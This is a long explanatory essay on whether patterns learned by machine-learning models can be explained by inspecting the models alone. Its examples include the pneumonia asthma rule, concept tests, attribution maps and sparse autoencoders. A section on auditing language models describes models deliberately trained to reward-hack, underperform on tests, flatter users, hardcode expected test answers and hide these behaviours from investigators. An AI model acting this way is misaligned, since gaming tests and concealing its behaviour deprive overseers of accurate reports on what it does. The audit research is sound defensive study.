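# Whether machine-learned correlations can be explained without prior causal and value knowledge

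## What it means to explain a pattern a machine has learned

Machine learning fits a computer model to recorded examples instead of having people write its rules by hand. A training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs agree with the recorded outcomes, and people then use the model to predict new cases. The model can come to depend on a regularity that no human had noticed. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to make such models understandable, can often inspect every number inside the model. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether enough inspection will explain the regularity, or whether the explainer must already know something about causes in the world and about what matters to people.

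### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large project involving several institutions tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to hospitalize. The models had to estimate each patient's probability of dying, so that doctors could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Outpatient care would save money and be safer for the low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

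Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each input a single weight and adds up the results. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk of death to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers also trained a less accurate system that produced if-then rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

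In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), the computer scientist Rich Caruana recalls asking the project's doctors about the rule. They regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but after some thought they said the rule was probably a true pattern in the data. Asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help sooner, and hospitals would have admitted most of them immediately, some straight to intensive care. This fast, aggressive treatment had lowered their death rate below that of other patients.

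The project's researchers then decided against using the neural networks on real patients and chose logistic regression. It had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it by changing the asthma weight from negative to zero or a positive number. They could have patched the networks too, for example by retraining them without asthmatics, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that they could not see. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive care, and a network that had learned to score them as low-risk would recommend sending them home.

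In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, went back to one of the project's datasets with a newer kind of model, which they designed to be both accurate and readable. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where each x is an item in the patient's record, y is the outcome, and β₀ is a baseline. Each f is a curve, fitted to the data, that turns one item (or a pair of items) into points of risk. The function g converts the probability of death into a scale on which the points simply add up. The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, with 46 items for each. The finished model had 56 terms, one graph for each item and ten heat maps for pairs, so a person could look at all of it. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression.

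The graph for asthma again showed it lowering the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues describe repairing the model by deleting the term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma adds risk. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which nobody had recognised in the 1990s. They suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, and wanted to investigate further before editing those terms. They state the intensive-care explanation of the asthma rule as fact, whereas Caruana's later account includes "probably". He recalls that the doctors reasoned from their knowledge of how hospitals treat asthmatics, which gave them a good hypothesis.

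### Three questions about one rule

Someone who encounters the asthma rule may want to know why the model gives this patient a lower risk. That calls for a model explanation, an account of why the model gives a particular output. Here the complete explanation is that the patient has asthma and the asthma graph subtracts points.

A doctor is more likely to want to know why asthmatics in the records died less often. That calls for a world explanation, an account of why the pattern holds outside the model. The 46 items did not include intensive care, so studying the graphs could not have revealed its role. Other graphs in the same model also show patterns without explaining them. Predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement, with its changes in activity and health insurance. They consider that the second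 might arise because doctors treat the very old differently, or might be an artefact of the model. They could not tell from the curve which explanation was right.

Readability did help them question the data. The heart-rate graph had such an odd shape that they checked the data and found no patient with a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Apparently whoever compiled the records had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

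Another question is whether the pattern is a good reason to act. Caruana points out that an insurer deciding how much money to set aside should keep the asthma term, because it makes the forecasts more accurate. A hospital deciding whom to send home should not keep it. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) labels the unrepaired model correct for actuarial use. The insurer and the hospital can agree on why asthmatics survived and still need different models. The difference is partly causal, because the insurer forecasts deaths under the care patients will actually receive, while the hospital is about to change that care. It is also partly about value, since the hospital must weigh an avoidable death against an unnecessary admission.

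The model's readability provided only a model explanation. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas draw a related, more general distinction in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). They call a model inscrutable when its rules are too complex, numerous and interdependent for anyone to follow, and nonintuitive when people can follow the rules but can't give a sensible account of why they should work. They borrow an example from the lawyer Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to someone based on the fruit that person eats at breakfast, a rule everyone could see but nobody could make sense of.

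By this standard the asthma rule was an easy case, because the doctors already had the knowledge needed to explain it. Selbst and Barocas reserve "counterintuitive" for results that run opposite to expectation, and the rule qualified because it contradicted what the doctors believed about asthma. When a pattern is new to everyone, there may be no expert who can explain it.

### The basic terms

A learned correlation, or pattern, is a statistical relationship between inputs and outcomes that a model picked up from its training data. In the pneumonia records, for example, patients with asthma were more likely to survive.

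A feature is a property of the input that a model uses. It can be an entry in a record, such as age, or something the model learns to extract. The textbook chapter *Importance of Interpretability* gives the example of an image classifier that mistook some huskies for wolves because it used snow in the picture as a feature.

A model's internals are the numbers inside it, namely the weights, which are set during training, and the activations, which the model computes anew for each input. The asthma weight in the project's logistic regression is a very simple example.

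Explanation by inspection, or inspection for short, means trying to explain a pattern by examining and intervening on the model alone, with no further evidence about the world. It would include deleting the asthma term and rerunning the model on the same patients, but not asking a doctor about the pattern.

Causal knowledge is knowledge of what would change if something were altered, rather than of what occurs together. Google once built a system that predicted flu outbreaks from internet searches, but it missed many outbreaks when people's search habits changed. The relevant causal knowledge in this case is that searching for "fever" doesn't give anyone the flu.

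Value knowledge is knowledge of what matters to the people concerned: which outcomes are good or bad, which reasons are admissible, and which contrasts are worth explaining. An example is knowing that a preventable death at home is worse than an unnecessary night in hospital.

### How a neural network turns an input into an output

The parts of a neural network don't come with clinical names, unlike those of the model behind the asthma graph. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, describe a network as layers of simple units: an input layer that receives the data, hidden layers that process it, and an output layer that delivers the prediction. Each hidden unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the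 unit's activation. Training makes many small changes to the weights and constants, each in a direction that reduces the error on the training examples.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand. Let each input be 0 or 1, and let

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

With inputs 1 and 0, the activations are h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, and the output is 1. With inputs 1 and 1, the activations are h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, and the output is 0. With inputs 0 and 0, the output is also 0. The output is therefore 1 when exactly one input is 1, which is how a stairwell lamp with a switch at each end behaves.

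Inspection gives a complete account of this calculation but does not show whether the network represents a lamp. The same numbers could describe two coins, with an output of 1 when they land on different faces, and only the person who encoded the inputs knows whether the network represents the lamp or the coins.

Even the calculation is hard to follow in networks of useful size. Beisbart and Räz note that scientists can know every parameter and still not understand the network's dynamics. So many units interact that nobody can easily match their activity to features people recognise in the data.

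### Access, link and semantic opacity

The philosophers Facchini and Termine argue in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* that whether a model is opaque depends on who is asking and for what purpose. They reject the common description of neural networks as black boxes and short lists of rules as transparent, which treats opacity as a property of the model alone. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease, they write, would probably find a decision tree and a deep network equally opaque, since neither shows the mechanism. They distinguish three ways in which a model can remain unexplained.

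Access opacity is limited knowledge of where a system's relevant parts are and what each of them does. It can come from secrecy, the user's lack of training, or the system's complexity, and it can affect the training data and the training procedure as well as the finished model. When a company publishes a model's weights, they are no longer secret, but the model is still just as complex.

Link opacity arises when scientists use a model to study a phenomenon and the model conveys too little about the causes, mechanisms or laws behind it. It resembles what the philosopher Emily Sullivan calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Facchini and Termine grant that a learning system could easily recover Charles's law, which relates the volume of a gas to its temperature, from enough measurements. They don't think the same is true of Gauss's law, because it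 relates electric charge to an unobservable field that physicists had to postulate.

Semantic opacity is the inability to say what a model's stored contents mean, or what the steps that manipulate them mean. In a rule such as "if the patient has asthma, the risk is lower", each term refers to something in the clinic. A weight in a neural network has its value because that value helped reduce prediction error, and it has no standard interpretation. Interpreting it can require theory about the same domain the model was meant to help us understand.

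None of the three kinds of opacity is necessary or sufficient for another, though they interact. For instance, semantic opacity brings link opacity with it, because nobody can use the relevant parts of a model to understand the phenomenon without knowing what those parts mean. The readable pneumonia model shows that link opacity can also occur without the other two. Its users had full access to it, and each graph carried a clinical label, yet it was link-opaque until someone who knew hospital practice supplied the cause. The networks of the 1990s were also access-opaque, and their hidden units had no labels. None of the three kinds concerns whether a pattern is a good reason to act.

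### Two opposed theses

The strong thesis is that nobody can explain a previously unknown pattern without prior causal and value knowledge. No author quoted here states it quite so bluntly, and different writers argue for the causal and value parts.

Facchini and Termine argue that explaining machine-learned correlations requires prior causal knowledge. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of questions. The lowest level contains questions like "what if I see salt in the water?", the next "what if I add salt?", and the highest "what if I had added salt?" Answering a question at one level takes information from that level or a higher one. Observational data are enough only for questions about seeing, and a model fitted to such data has the same limit. To answer questions at the higher levels, a scientist needs a structural causal model, which is a set of equations and assumptions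 about what influences what. The assumptions usually take the form of a diagram, which someone has to supply because the data do not contain it.

On values, Selbst and Barocas observe that describing a rule does not settle whether it is defensible. People usually judge a described rule by intuition, often without admitting it. Intuition works when the rule is obviously sensible or obviously bad, but it fails for true patterns that exceed human imagination, which is where machine learning is most valuable. They think causal knowledge would not be enough to solve this problem, because a causal relationship can be as strange as a correlation and as hard to reconcile with people's values. They propose looking outside the model, at documents that record how its developers built it, which alternatives they rejected and what constraints they worked under.

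Much depends on what "prior" means. It could mean that people had the knowledge before the model was trained, as the pneumonia doctors did about intensive care. In a weaker sense, it means only that the knowledge comes from somewhere other than the model, so a team could find the pattern first and run the experiment afterwards.

The opposite thesis is that full access to a model's features and internals is enough to explain the patterns it has learned. This thesis fits most naturally with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to identify the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field's guiding belief is that neural networks can be described mechanistically in a way humans can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give the fullest philosophical defence in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations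 in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract.

They first point out that researchers know every weight in a network exactly, can repeat any experiment on it perfectly, and can intervene on it at any point. They add that training data inherit structure from the world, so a model that performs well on new cases must have captured some of that structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore want people to believe a model's prediction because of the reasoning inside it, not merely because the model has been right before. *Importance of Interpretability* similarly treats the model as a source of knowledge that interpretability can extract.

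By their standard, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations, layer by layer, over a given range of inputs. Matching outputs is not enough. For the small network above, "the output is 1 when the inputs differ" predicts every output, but "count the ones, then subtract two if there are two of them" is the faithful explanation because it describes the steps the network follows.

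Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that such explanations exist for large networks in a form that people can understand. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. They also think that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and on what that person wants to do with it, and that it is a mistake to hope that data alone will supply one. So even the nearest defenders of the thesis do not defend its strongest version. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also take the network itself as the thing to explain and treat its application, such as medical diagnosis, as secondary. By their definition, a faithful explanation of the pneumonia network could be complete without mentioning intensive care.

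## Finding a pattern inside a model when nobody knows what to look for

The pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule because one of their systems produced rules that a person could read. Their neural networks contained no list of readable rules. Researchers have since developed several ways to search a network for patterns, but some work only after the user has named the pattern, so they can't find one that nobody has thought of.

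### Tests for a concept the user can name

Concept tests rely most on the user already suspecting a pattern, because they measure how strongly a model's output depends on a property that the user chooses. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) applied a concept test called TCAV to a network that sorts X-rays of children's hands into five stages of bone development.

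The user starts by collecting examples of the concept. Adebayo and colleagues used 325 images on which a radiologist had marked regions such as the wrist and particular finger joints. The user runs the examples and some other images through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's weights form a vector v, which points roughly from activations without the concept towards activations with it. For an input x and an output class k, the user then computes

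S = ∇hₖ(a(x)) · v

where a(x) is the list of activations at that layer, hₖ is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for class k, and ∇hₖ gives the rate at which the score changes as each activation increases. If S is positive, pushing the activations towards the concept raises the score. The result concerns one concept and one class. A chance difference between the two groups of images could produce a misleading vector, so Adebayo and colleagues trained the classifier 100 times and tested the results for statistical significance.

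Researchers also use the linear classifier by itself, as a probe. Given examples labelled for a concept, a probe measures how well the activations reveal whether the concept is present. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking whether a vision model represents eyes. The user doesn't have to guess which prediction the concept affects. But a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

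The pneumonia researchers could have used a concept test to discover that a network scored pregnant women as low-risk, but only if someone had thought to test for pregnancy.

### Scores for pixels and training examples

Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to an output, without requiring the user to specify a concept. The simplest method uses the gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the model's score F changes as one input xᵢ increases and the others stay fixed. In the logistic regression from the pneumonia project, the gradient of the weighted sum with respect to asthma is the asthma weight. In a deep network, the gradient differs between images, so the user computes it for each one.

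Adebayo and colleagues tested the plain gradient and three refinements of it. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the image, 50 in their case, each with different random noise. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works back through the network. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image, often an all-black one, to the real image:

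attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here b is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In all four methods, the user supplies a trained network, an image and the output to explain, and gets back one number per pixel, usually shown as a heat map. Shapley values, discussed later in connection with causes, are similar scores.

A heat map shows only locations. A bright patch over the corner of an X-ray could mean that the network relies on a letter printed there, or on the brightness of the film, and the user has to work out which. The choice of image matters too, because a heat map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight a hospital tag that the network relies on in other images.

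Another family of methods ranks training examples. The user picks a test image and asks how the model's loss on it, a measure of error, would change if a given training example had counted for more. Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining the model:

I(xₜ, xᵢ) = −∇ℓ(xₜ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xᵢ)

where xₜ is the test image, xᵢ the training example and ℓ the loss. The gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If the most influential examples all carry the same hospital tag, an attentive user may notice. This again depends on having picked a tagged test image.

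### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders produce a long list of candidate features, which the user must then interpret. Researchers record a network's activations on a large collection of unlabelled text or images, then train a second network to express each set of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They use these entries as the candidate features instead of the network's own units because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

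Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out the usual form. An encoder turns an activation vector x, which has D numbers, into a code z, which has M numbers and can be much longer than x. A decoder then computes the reconstruction x̂ = Wz + b, where each column of W is one dictionary entry and b is a constant vector. Training minimises

L = ‖x̂ − x‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x̂ and x. In the second term, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the code z, and λ is a positive number that weights this sum. A larger λ produces more zeros in z.

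Suppose x = (3, 4), b is zero, and the dictionary contains the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The codes (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both reconstruct x exactly, but the first has a penalty of 7λ and the second a penalty of 5λ. The second code, which has a single active entry, therefore has the lower loss.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) first states the penalty as λ‖z‖₀, where ‖z‖₀ is the number of nonzero values in the code. This count measures sparsity more literally than the sum of absolute values, but it changes in jumps, so training by small adjustments can't easily reduce it, and the sum is used instead. Another common version has no penalty. It keeps the K largest values in the code, where K is much smaller than M, and sets the rest to zero.

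The user ends up with M numbered, unnamed features and can look up the inputs that activate each one most. Peng and colleagues describe a feature from a dictionary of news headlines that was active on headlines about protests, and another from general text that was active on mentions of the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish. Labeling a feature is a further step with its own problems.

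The user still makes choices, namely the data, the layer, the size of the dictionary and the degree of sparsity. A dictionary with 16,384 entries, the size that Beattie and colleagues used, is also too long to read through, so the user needs a question by which to rank them. In their study of *Heliconius* butterflies, Beattie and colleagues asked which features distinguish two subspecies that look alike. They scored each feature by

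selectivity = 2 |U/(n₁n₂) − 0.5|

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images of each subspecies, and U counts the pairs, one image from each, in which the feature is more active in the first. A selectivity of 1 means that the feature separates the subspecies perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Somebody had to label the subspecies, but nobody had to describe a wing marking.

### The planted artefacts of 2022

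Before 2022, several demonstrations had suggested that explanation methods could expose flaws in a model, such as relying on snow to identify wolves. Adebayo and colleagues argued that in the successful cases, the user often already knew about or suspected the problem. They tested what happens when the user does not know what is wrong.

This required Adebayo and colleagues to have models with known flaws. They took X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees, and photographs of ten breeds of dog, and altered the training images of one class in each collection by adding a hospital tag reading "MGH", adding vertical stripes, or blurring the background. If every X-ray of a child before puberty carries the tag, a network can recognise that class by the tag alone. The tag is then a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts well in the data but is wrong to rely on for the purpose at hand. They acknowledge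 that deciding which patterns are spurious ultimately takes domain expertise.

They then confirmed that the models had learned to rely on the artefact by adding it to images that a model had placed in other classes and measuring how often the prediction switched to the artefact's class. They counted a model as spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as clean if it happened less than 10% of the time for every artefact and class.

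The heat maps worked reasonably well for a user who already suspected the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with an ideal map that highlighted only the artefact, using a visual similarity index that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The four gradient methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for tagged hand X-rays, but between 0.13 and 0.21 for the blurred background, so even a user who suspected the blur could not have confirmed it from the maps.

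The maps could also lead a user to conclude wrongly that a clean model depended on the tag. When clean models processed tagged images, their heat maps still resembled the ideal map for a tag-reliant model, with scores from 0.41 to 0.81 depending on the method and the collection.

Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps from spurious and clean models on unaltered images, to imitate a user who doesn't know about the artefact. They concluded that nobody would notice the tag or the stripes from the maps. The similarity scores behind this conclusion are hard to interpret. For the tag, three of the four methods gave similarities between 0.32 and 0.42, which is roughly what they call weak similarity, so the maps from the two models did differ. But a user with only one model has no clean model to compare it with.

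When the researchers included the artefacts among the concepts to test, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it was less prone to false alarms. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as parts of the hand, they could not statistically distinguish the results for spurious models from those for clean ones. The researchers also examined a variant that uses image segments as candidate concepts, so nobody has to name any. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. Ranking the training examples revealed an artefact only if the user chose a test image that contained it.

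Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants saw a dog-breed model's predictions, either alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) how likely they were to recommend the model for use.

People who received no warning gave a spurious model a median rating of 4 when they saw only predictions and 3 when they saw any of the explanations. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Those who saw influential training examples also gave clean models a median of 3. Among people who received a warning, only those using TCAV rejected the spurious model, with a median of 2.

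### Information that people could not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations might contain more information than these measurements showed. They objected that the similarity scores were hard to interpret and impossible to compare between kinds of explanation. They constructed artificial heat maps, some ideal and some pure noise. The ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996 on the measure meant to imitate an uninformed user.

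Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human user with a classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 spurious models and 100 clean ones to recognise simple shapes. They generated explanations from 70 models of each kind and trained the classifier to tell which kind had produced a given explanation. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would get 0.5. In theory, the loss of a perfect classifier would measure how far the two sets of explanations differ, but real classifiers fell short, and they reported accuracy instead.

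On a collection of flat shapes, accuracy was 0.72 to 0.83 for heat maps and 0.80 to 0.89 for influential training examples. On a collection of three-dimensional shapes, accuracy for heat maps was at least 0.98, even for images from unaffected classes that contained no artefact. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heat maps that a person could have used.

This is good evidence that a planted artefact leaves traces in explanations of unrelated images, but weaker evidence that someone could find an unknown artefact. The classifier was given 140 correctly labelled models, half of which somebody who knew about the artefact had deliberately made spurious. It then judged new models with the same artefact. Cardozo and colleagues describe it as a classifier with sufficient prior knowledge, and they call for new techniques to use the hidden information.

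### Audits of language models with planted behaviours

More recent experiments apply the same idea to language models. Researchers train a model to have a hidden objective or habit, then ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such exercises from 2025. In one, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams identified a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a model's answers are scored during training. In the other, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could see only inputs and outputs failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests of their abilities.

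Human teams are scarce, and nobody can repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues automated it. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. For each behaviour, they trained some versions on sample conversations that demonstrate it and others on invented documents that describe it. They then gave each version one of two kinds of further training to stop it from disclosing the behaviour when asked, which produced 56 models.

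The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used another language model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, without looking inside it, and reached success rates between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools with access to the model's internals did worse than these on average. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker of the two trainings against disclosure, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training.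 Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

A sparse autoencoder clearly helped in one case. A model had learned to express scepticism whenever the conversation turned to specific laws on AI. The investigator discovered this in only one of 16 runs by chatting with the model, but in eight when it had features from the autoencoder, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 15 with tools that didn't use the model's internals. But this model was among the twelve on which Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools, and they had judged versions of each tool by whether its output was informative about behaviours they already knew.

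In one case where the autoencoder failed, a model had cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers to the tests. The autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a useful clue, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is much easier than coming up with the right one. They also conclude that how researchers set up a tool for the investigator matters as much as what the tool can do, though the setup may matter less as investigators become more capable.

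The investigator had more information than most people who inspect a model. Its instructions stated that someone had planted a behaviour, which meant there was something to find. Every behaviour also had a short description in ordinary language. A behaviour trained narrowly into a model may leave clearer traces than one that develops during ordinary training, so success here is weak evidence that an investigator could find patterns nobody designed.

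### Whether sparse autoencoders suit unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues defend sparse autoencoders as powerful tools for learning which concept answers a question. They say the autoencoders may be mediocre when the user already has a concept and wants to detect it or make a model express it.

The disappointing results that Peng and colleagues review concern known concepts. In one evaluation with 113 tasks, such as judging whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the language model's activations. In another, with 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected concepts better than sparse autoencoders did, and prompting was better at steering a model towards a concept. Such findings led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Peng and colleagues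 think the failure at detection makes sense because a reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activations.

A study by Rajiv Movva and colleagues looked for concepts that predict how much attention a news headline gets. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of headlines, selected the features that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than approaches without an autoencoder, and human raters found them more helpful. A simple probe couldn't have discovered these concepts, because someone would have had to propose each one first.

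The argument depends on what "unknown" means. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher can't say beforehand that it is the one that answers the question. Everyone understands surprise, but a researcher may not know that surprising headlines attract more clicks. Finding this out would be a real discovery, but an easier one than finding a pattern for which people have no concept. It would also be a discovery about headlines, and wouldn't show whether a particular click-prediction model uses surprise.

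The vision experiments have a similar limit. Beattie and colleagues compared autoencoder features with categories people had already marked in photographs. The best-matching features reached a mean average precision of 0.224, against 0.093 for principal component analysis, a standard method that summarises data by its main directions of variation. For the butterflies, their ranking consistently favoured features that matched traits biologists already use to tell the subspecies apart. They describe these results as rediscovery and leave the search for new traits to future work. A test against known categories can't show how well a method would find unknown ones, although failing it would be a reason to doubt the method.

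AuditBench also complicates the argument. Peng and colleagues list auditing among the promising uses, and a planted behaviour is unknown to the auditor in their sense, yet the autoencoders hardly improved the success rate. Their distinction may still explain why autoencoders do badly with known concepts, but it doesn't guarantee that they do well with unknown ones, because someone still has to pick out the relevant features and work out what they imply.

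### Whether another dictionary would contain the same features

Before treating a dictionary entry as a discovery about the model, a user would want to know whether a second autoencoder would find it too. This is a question of identifiability, or whether the evidence singles out one explanation. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) note in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that autoencoders can learn different features even when they differ only in random seed, which determines the random numbers used in training. A broad feature in a small dictionary can also split into several narrow ones in a larger one.

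They nevertheless defend the idea that there is a true set of features to find. Their theory assumes that a language model's representation of a text x has the form

f(x) = A z(x)

where the columns of A are M fixed directions and z(x) gives the strength of each feature in x, with at most K of them active at once. If the texts cover enough combinations of features, any smaller dictionary that reproduces the representations exactly must use at least 2K entries for some text. They illustrate the reasoning with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. This person might save effort with a single word, "sidewalktree", but would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own. The separate words "tree" and "sidewalk" work better over a wide range of scenes.

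Real dictionaries are usually too small to hold every feature, and they reproduce the activations only approximately. For these, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove under further assumptions that an autoencoder with m entries will recover feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of texts in which the feature is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all the features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. Common features should therefore reappear in every sufficiently large dictionary.

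They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the entries in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a close match in every larger one. When they trained autoencoders on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of the entries matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. Larger dictionaries also separated some features that smaller ones had combined. One entry in a small dictionary was active for both mathematical transformations and the *Transformers* films, while the largest dictionary had separate entries for them.

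These results make it hard to dismiss all dictionary entries as accidents of training. But the main experiments varied the size and the training data, not the random seed alone, so the earlier finding that changing the seed can change the features still stands. The evidence is also strongest for common features, which the theory covers and which persisted more often in the tests. A pattern that no human has noticed may well be rare, so a user who keeps only the features that recur across several dictionaries could discard it.

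The fact that a feature recurs or is easy to understand doesn't show that the model relies on it. Peng and colleagues mention early work in which researchers trained sparse autoencoders directly on images, with no other network involved, and still obtained recognisable features such as edges. Clear features may therefore largely reflect regularities in the data. A useful control is to repeat the procedure on a network with random weights, since any features found there can't reflect what the model learned in training.

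Even a stable feature can mislead someone who takes it at face value. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) examines feature absorption, in which a specific feature suppresses a more general one. For example, a tennis feature might not activate on pictures of tennis rackets because a racket feature suppresses it. A user who inspected only the tennis feature could conclude that the model does not connect rackets with tennis. Peng and colleagues respond to worries about unreliable features by proposing that the user check the suspected concept directly against the data, without the autoencoder, though the user must first put the feature into words.

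## Putting a machine's feature into words

A sparse autoencoder's features are numbered but not named. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the autoencoder's training score doesn't depend on whether anyone can make sense of its features, so somebody has to name them afterwards.

### From the top examples to a label

Usually, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most and writes a short description of what they have in common. The next step is to use the description to predict how active the feature will be on other inputs, and to compare the predictions with the real activations. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this procedure for individual neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, and other researchers later applied it to sparse autoencoders.

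An invented example shows how a label can go wrong. Suppose the ten passages that activate a feature most all come from wedding speeches, so the labeller writes "weddings". A tester then draws 200 new passages, including 20 about weddings, and finds that 60 activate the feature. Of those 60, 15 are wedding speeches and 45 are retirement speeches, birthday toasts and award ceremonies. The other five wedding passages, which are about dresses and catering, don't activate it. Wedding speeches ranked highest only because they contain the warmest praise, so the label fitted all ten top examples but missed three quarters of the new passages that activate the feature.

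The labeller tries again with "speeches praising someone in front of an audience". This predicts activity on 58 passages, and the feature is active on 56 of them. Suppose, though, that nearly every speech in the collection contains the word "tonight". A feature that responded only to that word would give almost the same result. A tester could separate the two explanations with a weather forecast that contains "tonight" and a lunchtime speech that doesn't, but only after thinking of the second explanation. Šekrst and Geld credit Bills and colleagues with recognising this limit. The score doesn't show whether a label captures what a feature does or something correlated with it, and a label with a high score may fail when the data change.

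The labeller uses existing concepts to decide what the ten passages share, and the tester uses them again to choose passages that could prove the label wrong. In *The Immortal Science of ML* (2025), the philosopher Mel Andrews argues more generally that a person needs a concept of a phenomenon even to treat several experiences as instances of it.

Researchers sometimes fix the available concepts in advance. Boge and de Regt, in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, describe a 2017 experiment that used pictures in which people had marked regions showing, for example, dogs. Bau and colleagues compared these regions with the parts of each picture that strongly activated particular units in a network. Some units matched dogs well, although the network was trained only to classify whole scenes. This method can find only concepts that someone has already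 marked.

In a second study, the same group identified units associated with trees in a network that generated pictures of churches. As the researchers switched these units off one by one, trees gradually disappeared from the pictures. This is better evidence for the label than a good match, because it shows what the units do in the network.

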